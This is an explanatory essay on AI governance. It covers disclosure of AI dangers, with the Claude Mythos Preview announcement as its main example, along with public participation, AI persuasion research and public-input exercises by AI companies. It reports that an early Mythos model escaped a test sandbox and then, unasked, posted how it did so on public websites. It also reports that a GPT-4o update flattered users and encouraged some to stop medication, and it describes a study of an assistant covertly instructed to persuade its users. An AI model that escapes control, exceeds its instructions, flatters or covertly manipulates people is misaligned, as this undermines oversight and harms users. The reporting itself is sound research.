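Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a company deciding whether to reveal that its AI is dangerous. A public warning helps defenders, who can fix vulnerable software or tighten access. But advanced projects produce more dangerous findings than others do, so rivals can also take a warning as a sign that the company is ahead. A rival may then start a training run sooner or reassign its best engineers to help it catch up.

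Suppose that 60% of companies with evidence of a danger are well ahead (q = 0.6), and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the company is well ahead (u = 0.5). If a rival speeds up, an advanced company loses 2 (K_H = 2) and any other company loses 1 (K_L = 1), because the advanced company has a more valuable lead. A company gains b from giving a warning, which includes its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward, such as a subsidy. Each company also bears a cost of preparing the warning, which varies from case to case.

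If the rival chased every warning, so many advanced companies would keep quiet that a warning would no longer be much of a sign of progress, and chasing would not be worthwhile. But if it ignored every warning, 60% of them would come from advanced companies, which would make chasing worthwhile. It therefore chases each warning with probability b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u). With these numbers, b† is 4.

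Suppose a government wants more warnings and raises b from 2 to 3. The number of warnings rises by half, but the chance that a rival chases each one also rises, from 50% to 75%, so the total number of chases more than doubles. Half of the warnings still come from advanced companies, so an official who examined the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and see no sign that the race had intensified.

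Warnings can still lower the overall risk of an accident. They do so if the protection they bring is greater than the extra risk from a chase multiplied by the chance that a chase occurs. The protection must therefore exceed half of the extra risk when b is 2, and three quarters when b is 3.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always pass this test if companies receive no outside reward. A company that would suffer in the same accident, and that bears the costs of both the warning and the chase, issues a warning only if it expects the warning to make that accident less likely. Subsidies and good publicity weaken this guarantee because a company may then warn for the reward. The guarantee is also weaker when a warning protects the company's own customers while the chase endangers everyone else.

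In Ding's numerical example, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the chance that rivals chase after each public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large. If rivals often chased public warnings, advanced companies would all report confidentially, and the remaining public warnings would come from companies not worth chasing.

If a law made every company warn in public, advanced companies could no longer stay silent, so 60% of warnings would come from them and rivals would chase every time. Defenders would hear about every danger, but the warnings would reduce risk only if the protection outweighed all the extra risk from a chase. This is one argument for California's decision to keep incident reports out of its public records, although those reports go to a disaster agency and not necessarily to the people who could fix the problem.

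### The Claude Mythos Preview announcement

Ding's main real-world example is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that an unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

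Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Defenders clearly benefited. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the developers of the Firefox browser had fixed 271 flaws in a single version, over ten times as many as they had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. But volunteers who maintain free software could not keep up. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

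Anthropic had also confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. It said the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. The time it takes to act on a warning limits how quickly the warning can protect people.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Simon Willison, an independent software developer, took the danger more seriously in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Both could be right, since a real danger can also be good publicity. But publicity is a reward separate from any reduction in risk, so Anthropic's choice to speak does not prove that the announcement lowered risk overall.

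Public records also can't establish whether the announcement made any rival speed up. OpenAI expanded its own programme of cybersecurity access for trusted users soon afterwards, but that programme had been running since February, and giving defenders access to an AI model is different from racing to build a stronger one. A researcher would need OpenAI's research and computing schedules from before April to detect a change of pace.

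Even if a rival did speed up, the warning might not have been the reason. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published benchmark scores and a 244-page model card alongside the warning, so rivals could read about the company's progress directly without having to infer it. The UK AI Security Institute also noted that cyber abilities were already improving rapidly across the industry, in an assessment quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A rival that produced a similar model a few months later may have been on course to do so anyway.

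Ding's distinction between defenders and rivals is also less clear in this case. Google needed to know about the flaws because it maintains a major browser and operating system, but it also trains frontier models that compete with Claude. If a confidential channel had included Google, at least one rival would have learned what Anthropic could do.

There is better evidence that news of progress can change a rival's plans. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of how it came to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company launched a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours that someone outside had made a breakthrough. In Ding's model, though, learning that a technology is dangerous gives a rival some reason to hold back. The rumours were about a mathematical proof and came with no warning of danger, so they gave OpenAI no such reason.

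### Code, capabilities, goals and dangerous details

The Mythos announcement combined a warning, test scores and technical findings. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about each of such kinds of information should be judged separately, because a developer can be open about some and closed about others.

His main worry is openness about source code and scientific methods. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and can be added only once the rest of an AI system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can stop and build it. In a tight race, a developer that stops may lose the lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

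Bostrom also gives several arguments for openness. Outsiders can correct groupthink, and this may help safety work more than capabilities work, because it is easier to fool oneself about whether an AI system is safe than about whether it performs well. Sharing methods also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI. His verdicts differ accordingly:

- Openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else.
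- Openness about goals and how a developer governs itself is generally welcome, since rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners.
- Openness about capabilities is mixed. It helps society to prepare, but it may intensify the race.
- Openness about code and methods costs less while advanced AI is far off, because the information will spread anyway before the final stage.

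A developer could therefore start open and become closed later, but if it can close whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

Much greater openness might weaken the incentive to race. If rivals could copy every new method at once, no company would gain much by finding one first. Bostrom considers a version of this effect and finds the overall result ambiguous. A rule that stops developers from profiting from their ideas could slow AI down by reducing investment, but it could also speed AI up by ending duplicated work.

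Some technical details are dangerous whether or not anyone is racing. Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers any risk from spreading true information. Armstrong and colleagues apply it to knowledge of a rival's capabilities, which does harm only through how competitors react to it. Instructions for breaking into a computer are more directly hazardous, because anyone who reads them can use them.

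Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the software flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. Publishing them would have given attackers a list of targets. For many of them, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. It releases the details once a fix is in place. Software companies have long followed a similar convention. Whoever finds a flaw usually waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

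During a safety test, researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from an isolated computing environment and contact one of them. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites.

Delaying disclosure works for software because a flaw stops being dangerous once users install the patch. It would work poorly for biology because nobody can patch the human body, so instructions for making a pathogen might be as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day. A company can still report that its AI model gave a novice dangerous help with a virus, and how it tested this, without publishing what the model wrote.

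### Which information, and for whom?

| Model | What it favours | Assumptions that drive the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Hiding capabilities from rivals, unless enmity is low and cutting corners counts for more than ability | Teams choose once, and the best score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Telling rivals about capabilities, unless small leads nearly decide the race | States choose once, and luck can overturn a lead |
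| Fudenberg and Koh | Telling rivals promptly about progress inside companies | Firms can watch each other, respond and share the same disaster |
| Ding | Telling defenders about dangers, through a confidential channel where possible | A warning hints at progress, and a rival still has time to catch up |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how a rival can respond to information. In the two models where everyone chooses once, a competitor that learns it is nearly level can only take more or less risk. When firms can watch each other for years, they can use the same knowledge to reward each other's restraint. In Ding's model, the rival can respond only once and has no agreement to slow down that it could protect.

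The effect of information also depends on whether it concerns progress or danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, and in Ding's, a confirmed hazard makes a rival less keen to rush. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states. It models two powers that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both powers believe that losing control would be bad enough, each does better to pause, whatever the other does. Confidence that superintelligence is achievable encourages racing.

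Between these extremes, Roussel and colleagues find cases in which each power would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. In these cases, a report on the dangers would not be enough, because each power would also need a way to check what the other was doing.

Together, the models give companies good reason to withhold methods and unpatched flaws, but little reason to withhold evidence that their AI is dangerous. The models include only competitors and defenders, leaving out regulators who could halt a project, customers who could leave, and voters who could demand a law. A disclosure that speeds up a rival in Ding's model might, in reality, also lead a government to restrain both companies. The models are therefore more useful for identifying one danger of disclosure than for judging whether a company should disclose.

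The kind of information that Anthropic redacted is the hardest to classify. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration is a warning of danger, but rivals can also learn from it that they may be falling behind. While companies have no agreement to slow down, publishing the evidence behind the estimate could well encourage rivals to try to catch up. If the companies did reach an agreement, each would need this same kind of evidence to check that the others were complying.

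## Why might public participation lead to safer decisions?

The race models leave out voters, who would bear much of the harm from an AI disaster. Advocates make four main arguments that involving the public would make decisions safer, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others. The arguments concern what ordinary people know, how well groups judge, whose interests a decision serves, and whether people accept the result.

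### Harms that designers miss

An AI system can harm people in ways that depend on how they live, and those people know their own lives better than the designers do. If designers hear from them early enough and change the system, fewer people get hurt.

Gilman gives the example of Joe Clark, who lost a food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. He had to upload documents to the state's website to prove his identity, but the site did not work fully on a smartphone, which is how Clark and about a third of people on low incomes get online. The instructions were confusing, the system kept freezing, and the agency had no staff to help. Testing the site with a few smartphone users would have exposed the problem.

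Environmental policy provides broader evidence. Federal agencies in the United States have had to study the effects of major projects and take public comments for more than fifty years. A National Academies review that Gilman quotes found that "on average, public participation is associated with better results". This is only a correlation, and it may arise because well-run agencies consult the public more.

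These examples concern ordinary harms that people have already experienced. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, so no group of victims can describe what the developer overlooked. Virologists and security researchers know more than the general public about how one might begin. A company can also learn about everyday harms without giving the public a say in its decisions. *Democratising AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that when many people use a tool, they reveal uses and misuses its developers could not have tested or even imagined.

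The point about catastrophes seems right, so this argument applies mainly to societal risk. Even there, a company that learns about a harm may do nothing. In 2019 a landlord in Brooklyn told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants feared that the system would misidentify women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use the data to evict them. Their knowledge made a difference because they could also put pressure on the landlord. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord eventually dropped the plan.

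### Can a crowd judge better than an expert?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result now called the jury theorem. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more often than not, votes honestly, and makes mistakes independently of the others, then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

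If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On average, 55 or 56 of them choose correctly, and the number falls below the 51 needed for a majority only about one time in six. But if each voter is slightly worse than a coin toss, and right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

Adding voters improves the majority's accuracy much less when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that public debate is sound on three-quarters of questions, and each voter is right 60% of the time on those. On the remaining quarter, a misleading story spreads and each voter is right only 40% of the time. Voters are still right 55% of the time on average, but the majority can't be right much more than 75% of the time, however many people vote.

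| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, independent errors | 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45%, independent errors | 45% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 55% on average, shared errors | 55% | 74% | 75% |

Much of what the public believes about AI comes from the same films, news stories and company announcements, so shared errors are likely. Experts share errors too, since many trained in the same departments and work for the same few companies. The theorem therefore favours groups whose members learned about a question in different ways, whether or not they are experts.

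A more controversial result concerns groups that solve problems together instead of voting. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) simulated teams searching for the best answer to a problem and found that a team picked at random beat a team of the best individual performers.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation. They arranged 2,000 possible answers in a ring and gave each a random score from 1 to 100. Each simulated problem solver had three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with 12, 4 and 5 looked 12 places ahead and moved there if the score was higher, then did the same with 4 and 5, and repeated the cycle until none of the three numbers led to a higher score. The next solver on the team then started from that place. Teams of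 nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average score of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individual solvers. The random team scored higher in 97.6% of the runs.

The team of the best individuals lost because its members were so alike. In one run, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places and had fewer ways to get unstuck than a random team.

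Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, used this result to defend democracy. She argues that including more people in a decision tends to bring in more ways of thinking, which makes the group smarter. In *Democratic Reason*, she concludes that democracy is likely to make better decisions than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) questions whether a simulation of problem solvers can support such a broad claim.

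The mathematician Thompson challenged the result itself in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. Hong and Page had added a theorem to explain their simulation. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and that whenever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, another can improve on it. A group containing every kind of solver must then succeed, while a group of copies of the best solver sometimes fails. Thompson considered this trivial. The proof also relies on a choice that no employer or parliament faces, because it needs huge numbers of identical solvers. With six kinds of solver, for example, it might compare fifty picked at random with the best fifty out of 10,000, who would all be identical.

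Thompson also reproduced the simulation and built teams to be as diverse as possible. These teams did worse than the typical random team, so Thompson credited randomness rather than diversity.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn replied that most of these criticisms are mistaken or irrelevant, but found the point about randomness valuable. Grim and colleagues report that later work has found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones. They accept Hong and Page's simulation but object to calling its best performers experts, because the scores are random and a solver that does well on one problem is no better than any other on the next. When they gave neighbouring answers similar scores, so that skill carried over between problems, teams of experts usually won.

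Landemore has since given experts a larger role. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a draft review of the follow-up models, Landemore and Sakai (2024) conclude that diverse groups do best on unpredictable questions and experts do best on predictable ones. In one study where everyone searched for solutions at the same time, a roughly equal mix of experts and others did best on all but the least predictable problems.

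That suggests a division of labour for AI. Testing whether a model can help to make a known toxin is fairly predictable work, so it belongs to specialists. How millions of people will use a new technology is much harder to predict, so wider participation may help there. The review also notes that the diversity result does not apply to decisions with only two options. The result therefore doesn't show whether a public vote on releasing a model would be better than an expert decision, though it might help a government draft the conditions of release.

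A deeper problem is that people writing AI safety rules, unlike the simulated solvers, usually don't know at once when they have found a better answer. They may never learn whether a rule made a catastrophe less likely.

### People who bear the risk but not the profit

Even a badly informed public may have better incentives than a well-informed company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. If the company is worth $200 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 billion and it expects to profit from the release. The expected damage to everyone is $20 billion, so people who receive none of the profit have a strong reason to refuse. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) similarly lists reducing the influence of those who profit most from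 AI among the benefits of participation.

The conclusion depends on who gets the benefits. If the same model gave the public $30 billion worth of better medicine and cheaper services, people could reasonably accept the risk. A public vote would then represent their interests more fairly without making the decision safer.

A few large companies hold most of the power to decide how AI develops. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) compares AI developers to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects live well but have no guarantee that they will tomorrow. If a company consults the public only when it likes, and picks which suggestions to use, people still depend on its goodwill. A binding say in its decisions would protect people even if the company's leaders changed their minds.

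Critics of this argument doubt that the public can tell which risks are worth refusing. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The public's fears depended heavily on how dreadful and unfamiliar a danger seemed.

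The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion can make people ignore the odds almost entirely. In an experiment he cited, the typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

A frightened public could demand strict controls on a small but vivid danger and overlook a larger, less vivid one. More caution about one technology also doesn't always make people safer. A country that rejects nuclear power and burns coal instead may have more deaths as a result.

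Slovic noted that experts show many of the same biases as the public when they have to go beyond the data and rely on intuition. In one study from the 1970s, seven leading engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before it collapsed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. Experts on AI catastrophe have even less evidence to work with, because they have no past cases to learn from.

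Slovic also found that the public and experts disagreed partly because the public cared about more than the number of deaths, including whether a danger was voluntary and whether it could kill a great many people at once. When researchers asked the public to estimate yearly deaths, the answers were fairly close to the experts' figures. Someone can fear one disaster that kills 100,000 people more than 100,000 separate fatal accidents without being wrong about the number of deaths.

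A sensible approach is to let specialists estimate how likely a harm is and let the public decide how much risk is worth taking. This is difficult with frontier AI because specialists disagree widely about how likely harms are, and many of them work for the companies that want to release the models.

### Decisions that people accept

The last argument is that public participation can make safety rules more effective after they are adopted. People are more willing to accept a rule if they think the process was fair, even when they would have chosen differently. They are then more likely to obey it and less likely to support its repeal. A safety rule does little good if companies evade it or the next government repeals it.

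Ter-Minassian cites experimental work by Arras and Braun in which inclusive consultation made regulation seem more legitimate. This is weaker evidence that consultation increases compliance, because people can approve of a rule without obeying it. For frontier AI, compliance by companies also matters far more than compliance by the public, and companies must consider legal advice and possible fines. Public support probably helps more by making a law last. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure rules tend to weaken unless organised groups defend them, and the same may well be true of safety rules.

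One serious objection is that public acceptance would help bad rules last as well as good ones. Another is that AI may move too fast for the public to keep up. Ter-Minassian describes how governments followed epidemiologists rather than public opinion when they imposed Covid-19 lockdowns, and suggests that urgent decisions about AI may also need experts.

But lockdowns worked only as long as most people stayed at home, so they still depended on public acceptance. A government can also ask the public in advance what should trigger an emergency shutdown, then let officials act within hours when it happens. A fixed date for reviewing each rule would make mistakes easier to correct. Neither step would help if a company or government used a consultation to win approval for a decision it had already made.

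### Is more participation worth the cost?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, and thinks its advocates underestimate the drawbacks. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, use a lot of resources, create moral problems of its own and be the wrong response to injustice.

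The first and most important objection is that participation takes time and money and can produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. In politics, the justification is usually that a state coerces people, affects every part of their lives or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds nothing new on any of these counts. For example, a court that uses an algorithm was already coercive, and voters already have ways to control courts. He would rather improve existing democratic institutions.

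Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts use it. They call this coercion in a broader sense. They also argue that society alone is not to blame for a system's effects, because developers build values into the system, for instance when they decide what counts as fair.

This is coercion only in a very broad sense of the word. Catastrophic risk is a simpler basis for a reply, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic endangers people who have never used it and never agreed to its release. That effect is pervasive, but it does not show that the public must take part directly. Himmelreich's preference is closer to having parliaments and regulators act for the public, which they could do if they had the necessary power and knowledge.

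Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with him that current participation is often superficial. They note that the EU's AI Act only encourages developers to involve outsiders "when relevant". They want the law to require that an independent person trained in including the public join the design process. That person would suggest whom to involve and check what the developers did with the advice. Participants could contest the result. California's AB 1 would similarly place evaluators inside companies to look for dangers.

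They also want to explore other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives owned by workers and users, or public ownership at the local, national or global level. This would give people power that a company could not take back. But they admit that nobody has a clear plan for it, and the huge cost of computing power makes a frontier cooperative hard to imagine. Ownership could also weaken the argument from incentives, because members of a cooperative would share its profits and so might accept more risk than people with no stake in it.

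People still disagree, partly because they mean different things by "democratizing AI". *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common sceptical arguments as plausible but mistaken.

### Could AI talk the public out of caution?

All four arguments assume that the public forms its own judgements, but AI companies now make products that are very good at changing people's minds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in experiments with 19,145 participants, and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. All four companies have a strong interest in how the public votes on AI.

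Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for charity.

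The AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In daily life, people rarely set out to argue about policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

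After five weeks, only a third of these users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The secret campaign would have shifted a yes-or-no vote by about 1 percentage point, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 points.

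This is reassuring about ordinary elections, except very close ones, but less so about citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot spend days on one question. If members use chatbots to read up on AI policy, the subject will come up every time. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Its effect on opinions, measured against a balanced chatbot, was about five times that of the eight-week campaign, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

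AI models can weaken public judgement even if nobody intends it. If most citizens put their questions to the same few models, they will pick up the same mistakes, and the jury theorem will no longer give reason to expect larger groups to judge better. The organisers of an assembly can supply evidence from several sides and have experts answer questions in person, but they will find it much harder to control what members ask AI models on their phones in the evening.

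## Does public input make AI models safer?

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked members of the public how AI should behave. In one exercise, researchers trained two models that differed only in whether they followed the public's principles or the company's. Comparing the two models gives more direct evidence of the effect of public input than any theory of how well groups judge.

### How a thousand opinions became a model

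After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to behave in particular ways. Anthropic does this partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles, or constitution. The model writes pairs of responses to a prompt, an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and further training makes that kind of response more likely.

Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles for its Claude models, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles chosen by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

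The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also excluded the people least familiar with AI, those who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and each person had to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant ideas, which left 275 statements. They also dropped suggestions that training on a constitution could not implement, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

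To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72. If 95% of one group but only 40% of the other agreed, it scored 0.38, even if the first group was much larger. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, just above the score in the first example.

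*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority that is large and united enough to form its own group, but it does little for a small minority whose members are scattered across both groups.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

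### Was the public's model safer?

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
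| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0 | 22 |

The bias test uses questions that the model does not have enough information to answer, and measures how often it falls back on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's principles did so less often on every dimension, and was not measurably less capable. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic could have written such principles without public input, but the public supplied something the company had left out.

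The harmlessness result is less encouraging. Raters tried to provoke the models into harmful answers and chose the response they preferred. The 22-point gap in scores means they preferred one model about 53% of the time, a difference Huang and colleagues describe as only just statistically significant. In their text, they treat a higher score as more harmless, which would favour Anthropic's constitution, but in their table they label the same row "harmfulness". Either way, the difference is small, and the experiment gives no good evidence that the public's model was harder to misuse.

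The experiment also did not measure how closely each model followed its constitution. Some of their answers differed in suggestive ways. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, notes that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Participants also never had to say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so the researchers left those choices to the model.

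Anthropic trained this model for research and did not sell it. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model it released.

### OpenAI asked, then decided

OpenAI first funded outside experiments through a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. It then sought public input on its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

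OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise held that August, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time.

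This figure may be too high, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model partly on human preference data, which probably pulled it towards the participants' views. But OpenAI also deliberately chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ, so agreement on everyday requests could well be higher.

People disagreed with OpenAI's Model Spec mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content, rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content, and deferred a proposal about erotica.

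OpenAI's refusal is some evidence against the view that public input makes models safer, because the company was more cautious than the people it had asked. OpenAI explained that participants had judged each answer on its own, without considering what might happen across its whole platform. A political message tailored to one voter may be harmless, but the same feature could let someone manipulate millions of voters. Participants might have agreed if OpenAI had raised this concern with them, but it did not, nor did it check its final proposals with them.

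OpenAI also gives the public least influence over the rules that matter most for safety. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults, which users and developers can change, from hard rules, which they cannot. The hard rules cover matters such as catastrophic risk and direct physical harm. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in this hierarchy. Staff from several departments approve the final text, and a separate safety framework covers dangerous capabilities.

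There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since a survey is a poor way to decide how much a chatbot should reveal about viruses. But it means the exercise was mostly about how models should talk to people.

### Meta's community forums

Meta holds community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called Deliberative Polling. A representative sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. In some forums, a control group answered both surveys without joining the discussions.

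The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers a forum where 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers a 2024 forum where nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents.

In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record whatever the wearer sees (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Opposition to glasses that start recording automatically rose from 55% to 73%, partly because participants worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded. Support for having no rules on using the glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%.

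These look like safer preferences, but they would be hard to turn into policy. After the discussion, 68% of participants thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and only 39% wanted governments to decide. Participants rated each proposal separately, so most could oppose having no rules while fewer than half wanted governments or companies to make the rules.

In all ten national samples from the 2023 to 2025 forums, more people thought AI had a positive effect on their lives after discussion than before. In the 2025 American sample, the share rose from 38% to 47%. Some of them may have learned about uses they hadn't known of. Briefing materials that present AI as a set of product choices may also make it seem more manageable.

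A second forum that month involved Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal as well as Meta. Its 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to get approval before its final step. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced in the lab's *People Shaping AI* another round for 2026 with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

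Meta's use of the results is less clear. The company says they "inform" its product and policy decisions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that, after its earlier forums, Meta responded to criticism by promising to disclose more about how it used them. Yet Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, last updated in March 2026, lists what participants wanted without naming any product that changed as a result.

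### Complaints that worked

The clearest case of the public making a model safer came from user complaints, not a representative sample or vote. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later, OpenAI withdrew the update.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for a permanent reporting system. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience, and whoever ran the reporting system would look for patterns and act on them. American health agencies already collect reports of possible vaccine side effects in this way. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

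Social media is a poor substitute for a formal system because it favours problems that are funny, shocking or common, and flattery was all three. If a model gave bad advice only to people with a rare illness, few users would notice and their posts would probably not spread. A formal system could detect smaller patterns like this.

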